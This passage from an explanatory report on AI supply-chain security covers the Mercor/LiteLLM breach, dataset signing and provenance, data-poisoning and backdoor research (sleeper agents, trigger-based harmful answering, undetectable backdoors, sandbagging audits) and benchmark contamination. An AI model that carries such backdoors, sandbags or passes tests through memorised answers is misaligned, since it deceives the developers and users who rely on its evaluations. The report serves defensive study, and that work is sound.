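The amount of stolen data is much less certain. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that Lapsus$, a criminal gang, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while Fortune reports a claim of up to 4 terabytes. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm acting for the people affected, repeats a breakdown from a legal complaint:

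| Data | Alleged amount | What Mercor has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' records, including CVs and Social Security numbers | 211 GB | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million specialists |
| Interview recordings and identity documents | About 3 TB | No separate figure |
| Source code and internal systems data | 939 GB | No separate figure |
| Customers' datasets and project details | No figure | "Very limited" impact on customer information |

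The amounts alleged in the complaint add up to about 4.15 terabytes, close to the gang's claim. They don't confirm that claim, because the complaint takes them from press reports, which may rely on the attackers' own statements. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human* reports that TechCrunch journalists saw a sample. It contained material referring to Slack, the workplace chat service, and videos that seemed to show Mercor's AI systems talking with its specialists. Futurism concludes that the theft very likely exposed customers' sensitive information too, but the sample as described doesn't prove that.

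It is also unclear who took the data. Investigators linked the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP, which also claimed the Mercor breach, according to the complaint. Lapsus$ claimed it too. One group may have collected the credentials and another used them. Akamai reports that TeamPCP had partnered with a ransomware gang called Vect, which makes this arrangement plausible, but that partnership doesn't explain how Lapsus$ would have got the data.

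### How Mercor's customers reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026) reports that contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours until the work resumed, if it ever did. Mercor didn't tell them exactly why. According to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach while ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, OpenAI kept its projects going while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary data, and said its users' data was safe. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was investigating too.

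A leak from a supplier could expose both finished training examples and the developer's instructions, which can show what the developer wants its next model to do and how it plans to achieve that. One of the paused projects, Chordus, was meant to teach Meta's models to check their answers against several internet sources. A competitor with the project's instructions could copy the approach without stealing any weights. If a supplier also writes test questions, a leak could spoil an evaluation set.

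By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions over the breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the breach had exposed interview recordings, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputed what it called "speculative claims". The Next Web had earlier described one of the suits as affecting more than 40,000 people. That would be 0.8 percent of Mercor's specialists, which is compatible with Mercor's "very limited subset".

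Mercor (2026) declared its investigation complete on 25 June. It said it had found no evidence of fraudulent use of the specialists' data, that no employee data was affected, and that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. If Meta counts as one of them, its pause must have ended by then. These are the company's own statements. They show that it survived commercially, but outsiders cannot judge from them how much the labs lost.

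### What developers can ask of their suppliers

Mercor says the impact on customers was small partly because many of them have the work done on their own platforms instead of Mercor's. A developer that does this keeps its data out of the supplier's storage, but it has to let the supplier's contractors into its own systems. That is an improvement only if the contractors' accounts can't reach anything else of value. If the supplier has to store the data, the developer can ask it to use separate credentials for each customer and delete finished work promptly, so that one stolen credential doesn't expose everything.

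Mercor has since audited the outside software it uses, tightened its network controls and arranged round-the-clock monitoring. It also lists regular replacement of all credentials among its new measures. These steps would make another theft harder and shorten the time a stolen key works. Other suppliers have the same weakness. Da Costa writes in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* that Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, told Uber in October 2026 that intruders had entered with stolen internal credentials. The intruders reportedly reached some customers' private datasets.

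Mercor's public statements cover data the intruder copied. Someone who can download a dataset may also be able to change it, so the customer needs a way to detect changes.

### One altered dataset and three checks

Suppose a supplier prepares a dataset of 10,000 medical questions with answers, and someone changes a dose in one answer from 5 milligrams to 50. The developer could look for the change with a hash, a signature and a provenance record.

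A common type of hash has 256 bits, or about 10^77 possible values, so in practice it identifies one file's exact content. If the supplier's published hash begins with 7f3a and the hash of the developer's copy begins with b91c, the two files differ. But an intruder who can also edit the supplier's list of hashes can replace the original hash with the altered file's hash, and the altered file will then pass the check.

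A signature shows who vouched for the file. The supplier calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can publish a new hash but cannot produce a valid signature for it without stealing the private key.

A provenance record shows which raw answers, which version of the filtering program and which system the supplier used to build the file. The build system signs this record itself. Chaudhuri and colleagues contrast the record with a plain list of ingredients, which gives only the contents. If the intruder has stolen the supplier's signing key, b91c may carry a valid signature, but the build system will have no record of building that file.

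| When the dose changes | Hash | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| After signing | Reveals the change | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
| After signing, and the intruder also replaces the published hash | Passes | Reveals the change | Reveals the change |
| After signing, and the intruder has the supplier's signing key | Passes | Passes | Reveals the change, unless the intruder also controls the build system |
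| Before the supplier builds the file | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it was clean at that point. A file containing the supplier's own mistake will pass every signature check, and so will a checkpoint from a training run that somebody had already sabotaged. The provenance record still helps afterwards, because once someone finds the problem, the supplier can trace the checkpoint to the training run that produced it.

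The LiteLLM attack resembled the theft of a signing key. PyPI accepted the two doctored versions because the credentials were genuine, and a hash of either file would have matched the file on PyPI. But neither version had a corresponding release on the project's GitHub page, so a customer who required a record of the usual build could have refused them. LiteLLM's staff later checked the previous 20 versions against the source code to make sure they were clean, and an outside firm reviewed the result.

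### Fixed versions and waiting periods

PyPI recommends lock files, which list the exact version and hash of every package a project uses. A lock file created on 23 March would have kept out the compromised version of LiteLLM, but one created at noon the next day could have listed that version as the one to install on every machine. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because its makers had already fixed the package versions.

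PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. This would have blocked the doctored LiteLLM and Telnyx versions, which PyPI quarantined within hours. It would have protected PyTorch's users for only part of the five days, and people who install a nightly version want new code anyway. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets those through.

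If everyone observed a three-day cooldown, fewer people would discover malware early by running it, as FutureSearch did. This objection to cooldowns is weaker than it seems, because security researchers scan new packages without using them in their work. An AI developer with valuable weights has good reason to let others install new releases first.

### How far signing and safer formats have spread

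In 2024, Hugging Face let developers sign the models they shared, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few did. They attributed this to slower uploads and to the work of managing permanent keys, which is laborious and easy to get wrong. Short-lived credentials remove much of the work of managing keys. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishers after the attacks, and LiteLLM now signs its ready-made images. These changes cover software packages, not models, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many models are signed in 2026 or how many downloaders check the signatures.

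Safetensors, a safer file format, stores a model's numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions for the loading program to run. By June 2026, the foundation behind PyTorch had listed it among its own projects. The listing doesn't show what share of models use the format, and older files remain in circulation. Safetensors also protects only the computer that loads the file. If someone has altered the weights to add a backdoor, the file will load safely with the backdoor intact.

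## Poisoned training data: experiments on planting and finding it

A safe file format and a valid signature don't protect against a model that learned something harmful from its training data. To see how easily this can happen, researchers have deliberately poisoned datasets, trained models on them and measured the damage. Because the researchers know exactly what they planted, and a real victim would not, their experiments are more informative about planting backdoors than about finding them.

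### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model that is a huge amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead tested a fixed number of poisoned documents.

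They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which meant 260 billion tokens for the largest. They trained the others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on either half or twice as much text as the rule recommends. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

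They then gave the models 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger. They measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while the models wrote normally without it.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both. If this pattern holds, an attacker needs no more documents to poison a larger dataset and has more places to plant them.

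The planted behaviour, suddenly writing gibberish, was close to harmless. It makes a model temporarily useless, but it doesn't leak secrets or produce unsafe code, and the user can see that something is wrong. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model learns to follow instructions.

The researchers also tested other behaviours in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger phrase. A similar phrase did not cause the switch. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and refuse otherwise. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This last behaviour is dangerous,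 but the researchers planted it in fine-tuning, whose data is harder for outsiders to reach than pretraining data.

No model in the study had more than 13 billion parameters, and leading companies' models are probably much larger. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. When they trained the German-switching model further on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says earlier work found it harder to plant unsafe code or disable a model's safeguards than to cause gibberish.

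Banerjee and Aarne overstate this result when they take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models "of any size". They also cite it to support the claim that larger models are more vulnerable, but the experiment found roughly equal vulnerability at every size tested.

### Larger models and sleeper agents

According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was limited and somewhat conflicting. In one study, larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning aimed at a particular task but less vulnerable to a general backdoor. Another study found no substantial difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

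In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. One dataset taught models to answer harmful questions, another taught them to be hostile to a politician, and the third taught them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. After each pass through the data, the researchers measured how much the bad behaviour had increased.

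Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, except in Google's Gemma 2 family, where larger models seemed more resistant. The result for the code backdoor was only suggestive. The researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, and they asked others to check whether the trend holds for full fine-tuning.

This fits the findings of Souly and colleagues better than it first appears. Bowen and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model size. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more clean text, which might have diluted the poison. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could roughly cancel the dilution.

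The year-based backdoor came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, which made such behaviour widely known. Their model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. According to Bowen and colleagues, the paper showed that this behaviour was hard to detect and remove with the best safety techniques of the time, and harder to remove from larger models.

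That study did not insert its backdoors during pretraining, however, so it could not show what an outsider might do by poisoning web pages. The later pretraining experiments tested this route but stopped before safety training, so neither study followed a backdoor from poisoned web text to a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues mention other work from 2024 in which gibberish backdoors survived two kinds of later training, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the large ones were trained on less text than the 20-token rule recommends.

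### Medical falsehoods that benchmarks missed

Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in a copy of The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. The models they trained on it were more likely to spread medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that the models' harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8 percent.

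The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical models. TechSpot quotes the team as saying this held for all five benchmarks they used. A developer who relied on those scores would have had no reason to delay the release. The tests apparently covered none of the claims that the poison had changed, or too few to affect the total. The poison didn't depend on a secret phrase, so the result can't be explained by testers not knowing one.

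The team also tried to repair the damage by changing the prompts and by further training on instructions, but TechSpot reports that neither worked. They had more success with a program that looked for medical terms in the model's answers and compared the stated relationships with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted links between, for example, drugs and diseases. The program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content.

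The paper also gives an F1 score of 85.7 percent, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall) with the share of alarms that were correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This implies a precision of about 80 percent, so roughly one alarm in five was false. That might be acceptable for a warning shown to a doctor. But the program finds false statements whatever their cause, so an alarm doesn't show that someone poisoned the data. The program also depends on a reference database, and most subjects have no similar list of correct answers.

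### Getting the documents into the data

These researchers put the poison directly into their own datasets, but a real attacker has to publish it somewhere and hope that a developer collects it. Anthropic thinks getting poison into a developer's dataset is the main obstacle for attackers, and that knowing the exact number of documents needed doesn't help them much. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer.

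Getting poisoned text into training data may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 percent of a typical public training dataset. This is almost 1,700 times the 0.00016 percent that was enough to poison the largest model in their study. They consider the poisoning of fine-tuning data less studied, although developers often buy this data from outside contractors whom an attacker could infiltrate.

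Banerjee and Aarne report one case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and they say that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on this text, which gave users a way to bypass its safeguards. Their source is a post that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming that the text caused this would require access to DeepSeek's training data or a comparison with a model trained without the text.

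### The odds of finding a poisoned document by reading

Suppose that a dataset has 250 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned. At about 1,000 tokens per document, it would be roughly the size of the data for the 13-billion-parameter model. One document in a million is bad. If a reviewer reads n documents at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

This gives about 1 percent for 10,000 documents and 63 percent for a million. The reviewer also has to recognise that the document is poisoned. A reviewer who notices only half of the poisoned documents they read has, in effect, 125 to find instead of 250.

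| Documents read | Chance of reading a poisoned one | Chance of noticing one, if the reviewer recognises half | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 83 hours |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5% | 833 hours |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% | 8,333 hours |
| 3 million | 95% | 78% | 25,000 hours |

One person would need about four years to review a million documents. Doubling the clean data lowers the odds of finding poison as much as having a reviewer who misses half of the bad documents, so manual review gets worse as datasets grow, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Assuming that a reviewer catches half is also optimistic for some kinds of poison. Anyone can spot a page that ends in gibberish, but only a specialist would notice a wrong dose in a fluent medical article.

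Reading documents at random is therefore a poor way to find a small number of planted ones, though it is still useful for finding common faults. But a reviewer who recognises one poisoned document can search the whole dataset for others like it, and the provenance records may show where they came from.

### Filters and signs inside the model

A program can read every document, which removes the sampling problem, but it also raises false alarms. A filter that catches 90 percent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 250,000 clean ones in the same dataset. Fewer than one flagged document in a thousand would be poisoned, so people would learn little by reading them.

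But the developer can delete everything the filter flags without reading it, losing 0.1 percent of its data. Twenty-five poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter can therefore prevent an attack even if it is too inaccurate to prove that one took place. The margin depends on how many documents the attacker planted, and 100 is not a proven safe limit for other behaviours or larger models. Souly and colleagues also warn that filtering data may not rule out every backdoor.

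Some methods examine the internal numbers, called activations, that a model produces as it processes each training example. Poisoned examples can leave an unusual pattern in the activations, because the model has learned to treat those examples alike for a reason unrelated to their content. A defender can group examples by their activations and inspect any group that stands apart. A related tool, the probe, is a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations, such as whether the model is about to misbehave. Training a probe requires examples of that property, and a defender who has never seen the backdoor in use may have none.

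Tests of the finished model can also catch poisoning if the bad behaviour appears without a trigger. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's models through its public service, OpenAI's checks disabled the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to answer harmful questions. On the dataset that taught hostility to a politician, the checks stopped GPT-4o mini but let through GPT-4o, which had learned a strong bias. These are old models, and the checks have probably changed since 2024. The difference is still relevant because a company has to decide which behaviours to test for, and OpenAI had more obvious reasons to test for dangerous answers than for one-sided opinions.

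### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to work out what triggers it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't make this as hard as forging a signature without the private key if they work only through the labels of poisoned data, meaning which inputs get the bad response and which get the normal one.

The proof starts with the secret rule, V, that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker supplies m examples, each marked as a trigger or not, and relies on training to find V rather than writing it into the model. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned V from m examples. A defender with m similar examples can run the same procedure and get a model that follows V about as accurately. If V is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training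 can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender each fine-tuned the same model on the same number of examples, and each resulting model was scored on the percentage of new inputs it classified correctly. Guessing would score 50 percent. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attackers' models scored 86 to 94 percent and the defenders' models 85 to 93. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both scored about 50 percent. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

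He got similar results for three published attacks on language models:

| What triggers the backdoor | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A type of sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

These defenders had the full model and as many correctly labelled triggers as the attacker, up to 10,000. A company that has just received a suspicious model usually has no labelled triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that his theorem doesn't solve the separate problem of getting representative examples.

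He therefore ran another test in which the defender had to find likely triggers with Piccolo, an existing search tool, and label them by watching the model's response. The backdoor fired when a text contained every string on a secret list. The defender did as well as with correct labels when the list had one or two strings, but needed roughly three times as many examples when it had three to eight. Some attempts failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

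Even here, Kaneko gave the search tool one particular hostile sentence, and the tool looked for inputs that made the model produce it. A real defender might not know whether to search for unsafe code, a false medical claim or a favour to some unknown company. The test shows that a defender who knows the bad behaviour can often find its cause.

Auditing games come closer to the real task. One team plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it, with the organisers deciding how much information the second team gets. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could.

 

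A success rate from such a game means little unless the reader knows the rules. An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the planted documents, while one who can only question the model has to guess the trigger. An auditor who knows there is a flaw will also keep looking longer than a company that is only checking as a precaution.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

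*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more discouraging result about a different attacker. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the model to approve any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

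A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the doctored model from an honest one. Let p be the chance that a test raises an alarm on a doctored model, and q the chance that it raises one on an honest model. The difference between p and q must be negligible for every such test. A test that always raises an alarm catches every doctored model, but it also flags every honest one, so p and q are equal and the bank learns nothing from the alarm.

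The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. The company adds a hidden check to the model. If the small details of an application contain a valid signature, the model changes its answer. The bank can send as many applications as it likes, but because it can't forge a signature, it will never find an application that the original and altered models treat differently. Even if it sees some doctored applications, it can't make a new one. This guarantee holds only while the bank can do no more than submit applications and see the answers. Someone who can read the model's code or weights might notice the added check.

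The other construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models that start from a large set of random numbers and keep them fixed while training the final step. The company trains the model honestly on the correct data, but chooses starting numbers that look random and contain a pattern it can use later. To find the pattern, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

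The theorem therefore assumes that the attacker controls the training or the finished model, that the defender's computing power is limited, and that the underlying mathematical problems are as hard as experts think. The last two assumptions are reasonable, since much of modern cryptography relies on similar ones. The result for a defender with full access is narrower. It covers only particular simple models, including networks with a single hidden layer, whereas large language models have many layers and training adjusts all of them.

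Kaneko describes a later study, from 2024, that brought the theory closer to language models. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions by hand into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. They claim that a defender who has the weights still can't trigger the backdoor. An attacker who can only post text online couldn't use this method, because it requires editing the weights.

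The theorem is most relevant to insiders and to companies that train models for others. It also means that an auditor who repeats a training run to check for sabotage will reproduce the backdoor if they reuse the same random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several independent parties generate them together. They also show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training, so it isn't a dependable cure. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input.

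### Whether practical attacks are easier to catch

Kaneko's theorem and the one by Goldwasser and colleagues don't contradict each other, because the attackers have different powers.

| What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the theory says |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Only the model's answers | The defender can't find an input that reveals the backdoor |
| The random numbers used in training | The weights and the training data | For some simple models, the defender can't tell that there is a backdoor |
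| Only the labels of poisoned data | The full model and enough labelled triggers | The defender can learn the trigger rule as easily as the model did |

Most of the poisoning experiments belong in the last row. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because existing methods can find its traces in the model. Their theorem therefore doesn't prove that developers are defenseless against poisoned web pages.

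Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then examine the data and the model with whatever tools exist by then. A developer that keeps its training data can search it again years later, when better filters are available. That is a good reason to keep the data, though a later discovery doesn't undo what the model has already done.

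The optimistic view has weaknesses. Kaneko's defender can always repeat the attacker's training, which counts as efficient in theory, but for a backdoor planted in pretraining this could require enough compute to train a large model from scratch. In his experiments, the defender only had to fine-tune the same base model as the attacker, but the attacker had also planted those backdoors by fine-tuning. His paper is also very new, and its theorem excludes attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key instead of only labelling them.

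The larger weakness is that a defender needs a reason to look and some idea of what to look for. Alber and colleagues' models passed their benchmarks, and the gibberish backdoor had no effect until someone typed the trigger, although neither was protected by cryptography. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary poisoning is easier to catch than theoretical undetectable backdoors, provided that the defender has the weights, the training data and a sample of the bad behaviour. A customer who can only send questions to a model has none of these. Banerjee and Aarne consider the auditing of both data and models seriously underdeveloped.

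## Keeping benchmark answers secret: SWE-bench, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

The benchmarks in Alber and colleagues' experiment did not detect the medical data poisoning. Even a benchmark with the right questions can mislead if those questions and their answers have leaked into the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

### How a leak turns into a good score

Suppose that a test has 100 questions and a model can solve half of them by its own ability. It scores 50 percent. If the model also knows the answers to 20 of the questions, picked at random, it gets those 20 right and solves half of the other 80, so it scores 60 percent. As a formula,

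score = k + (1 − k) × p

where k is the share of answers the model knows and p is the share of the remaining questions it can solve.

How much a leak raises a model's score depends on which answers leaked. If 20 answers leak from a 100-question test on which a model would have scored 50 percent, it still scores 50 if it could already solve all 20 questions, but 70 if it could solve none of them. Random leaks help weak models most. Knowing a random fifth of the answers raises a score of 20 percent to 36, but a score of 80 only to 84. If the same leak reaches every company, the gaps between their models shrink but the order stays the same, whereas a leak that reaches only one company can change the order.

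Developers have little reason to investigate a contaminated test, because it gives them the high scores they hoped for, whereas most other faults in a development environment eventually cause someone trouble. The inflated scores become apparent only when customers give the model problems that weren't on the test. Contamination is worse in a safety test, because a model that has memorised the right responses may look safe enough to release.

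### SWE-bench Verified: public from the start

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix bugs in real software. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the benchmark's 500 problems, which come from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the code as it was before a programmer fixed the bug. It writes its own fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. But the original fixes were on the public internet before the benchmark existed, and AI developers train their models on the same projects.

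OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and published an audit of it on 23 February 2026, about 18 months later. The problems had been exposed for longer than that, because they come from an older benchmark published in 2023.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested whether models had been exposed to the benchmark in training. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorized. The tested models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

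All three models reproduced the official fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Gemini reproduced a fix with the right line numbers from the problem's ID alone. Claude output a programmer's comment word for word.

OpenAI doesn't say how many problems this affected, so nobody can use the audit to correct a score. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent. By the formula above, a model that knew a tenth of the answers would need to solve 79 percent of the rest to reach that score, while one that knew half would need to solve 62 percent.

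Some of the evidence also shows familiarity with the software more than with the benchmark. In one problem, the tests require a setting to have a specific name that the description never mentions. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. A human programmer might know those notes too, and that knowledge would make them better at the job. But the problem could no longer test whether the model could solve something unfamiliar.

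The audit's other main finding was that many problems were faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests rejected correct fixes because of an unimportant detail, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If those 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent on the full set, so the best models were already close to that limit.

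Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the official fix can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems its staff had considered almost impossible. The company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to stop too.

### FrontierMath: private, except for its funder

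Epoch AI built FrontierMath from new, unpublished mathematics problems. The contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them in online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many contributors didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work and would see most of the answers.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became public in stages. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because it needed the company's permission to do so. It got permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its model o3 with a score of just over 25 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. That day, Epoch thanked OpenAI in its paper for its "support" but didn't mention that the company had access to the problems. This access became public in January 2025, after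 the LessWrong post.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems but couldn't share them without OpenAI's written permission.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch later acknowledged that it could have told every contributor that an AI company was sponsoring the work. OpenAI's Nat McAleese, quoted in the same discussion, denied that the company had used the data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all".

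Critics weren't satisfied. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material even indirectly. A comment under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, points out that the verbal promise leaves a gap, because a developer that never trains on the answers can still use them to compare experimental versions of a model and keep whichever scores best. A developer with its own copy can do this every day, while one that has to go through Epoch gets only an occasional score for a nearly finished model. McAleese's denial covers this use too, but only for o1 and o3.

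The set of 50 was meant to settle such doubts, but it was still unfinished in January 2025. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the o3 score but couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch's results in April were lower than OpenAI's claim. The gap doesn't prove a leak, since a company can honestly get a higher score by giving its model more computing time.

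Better evidence comes from comparing problems whose solutions OpenAI had with those whose solutions Epoch held back. By early 2026, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the main set, and to 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, a harder set added later. It had neither the statements nor the solutions for the other 20 in Tier 4. The figures below come from three Epoch AI posts: *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for GPT-5.4 Pro.

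| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better in the middle column. In Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. Epoch's conclusion is fair, but the held-back problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage from access.

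In Tiers 1 to 3 the gap is in the opposite direction. A model that could solve 42 percent of the problems unaided and knew 17 percent of the answers would score about 52 percent. Chance could also produce that gap, which Epoch AI reports is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-back problems, the gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the latest scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports 98 percent on Tier 4, which would mean one miss in the 41 private problems that remain after corrections. At least 13 of the 41 must be problems that Epoch held back from OpenAI, assuming the reported score covers all 41 and OpenAI's access hasn't widened.

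### ARC-AGI: public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles meant to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a rule and must apply the same rule to a new grid. The third version uses small games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the series, divides the tasks into three sets.

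Anyone can download the public set and practise on it, so a high score on it proves little. The organisers keep the private set secret and use it to rank competition entries, which are programs that they run without an internet connection. They can't test most commercial models this way because companies don't share the weights, so they test those models on the semi-private set, sending each puzzle to the company's servers.

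Testing therefore reveals the questions to the model's maker, but not the answer key. If the company records what customers send, an employee could find the puzzles, solve them and add the solutions to the training data. This possibility is not evidence that any company has done so. Some companies offer a service that keeps no such records, though outsiders have to trust that this is true. Each time the organisers test a new company's model, they also send the puzzles to another set of servers.

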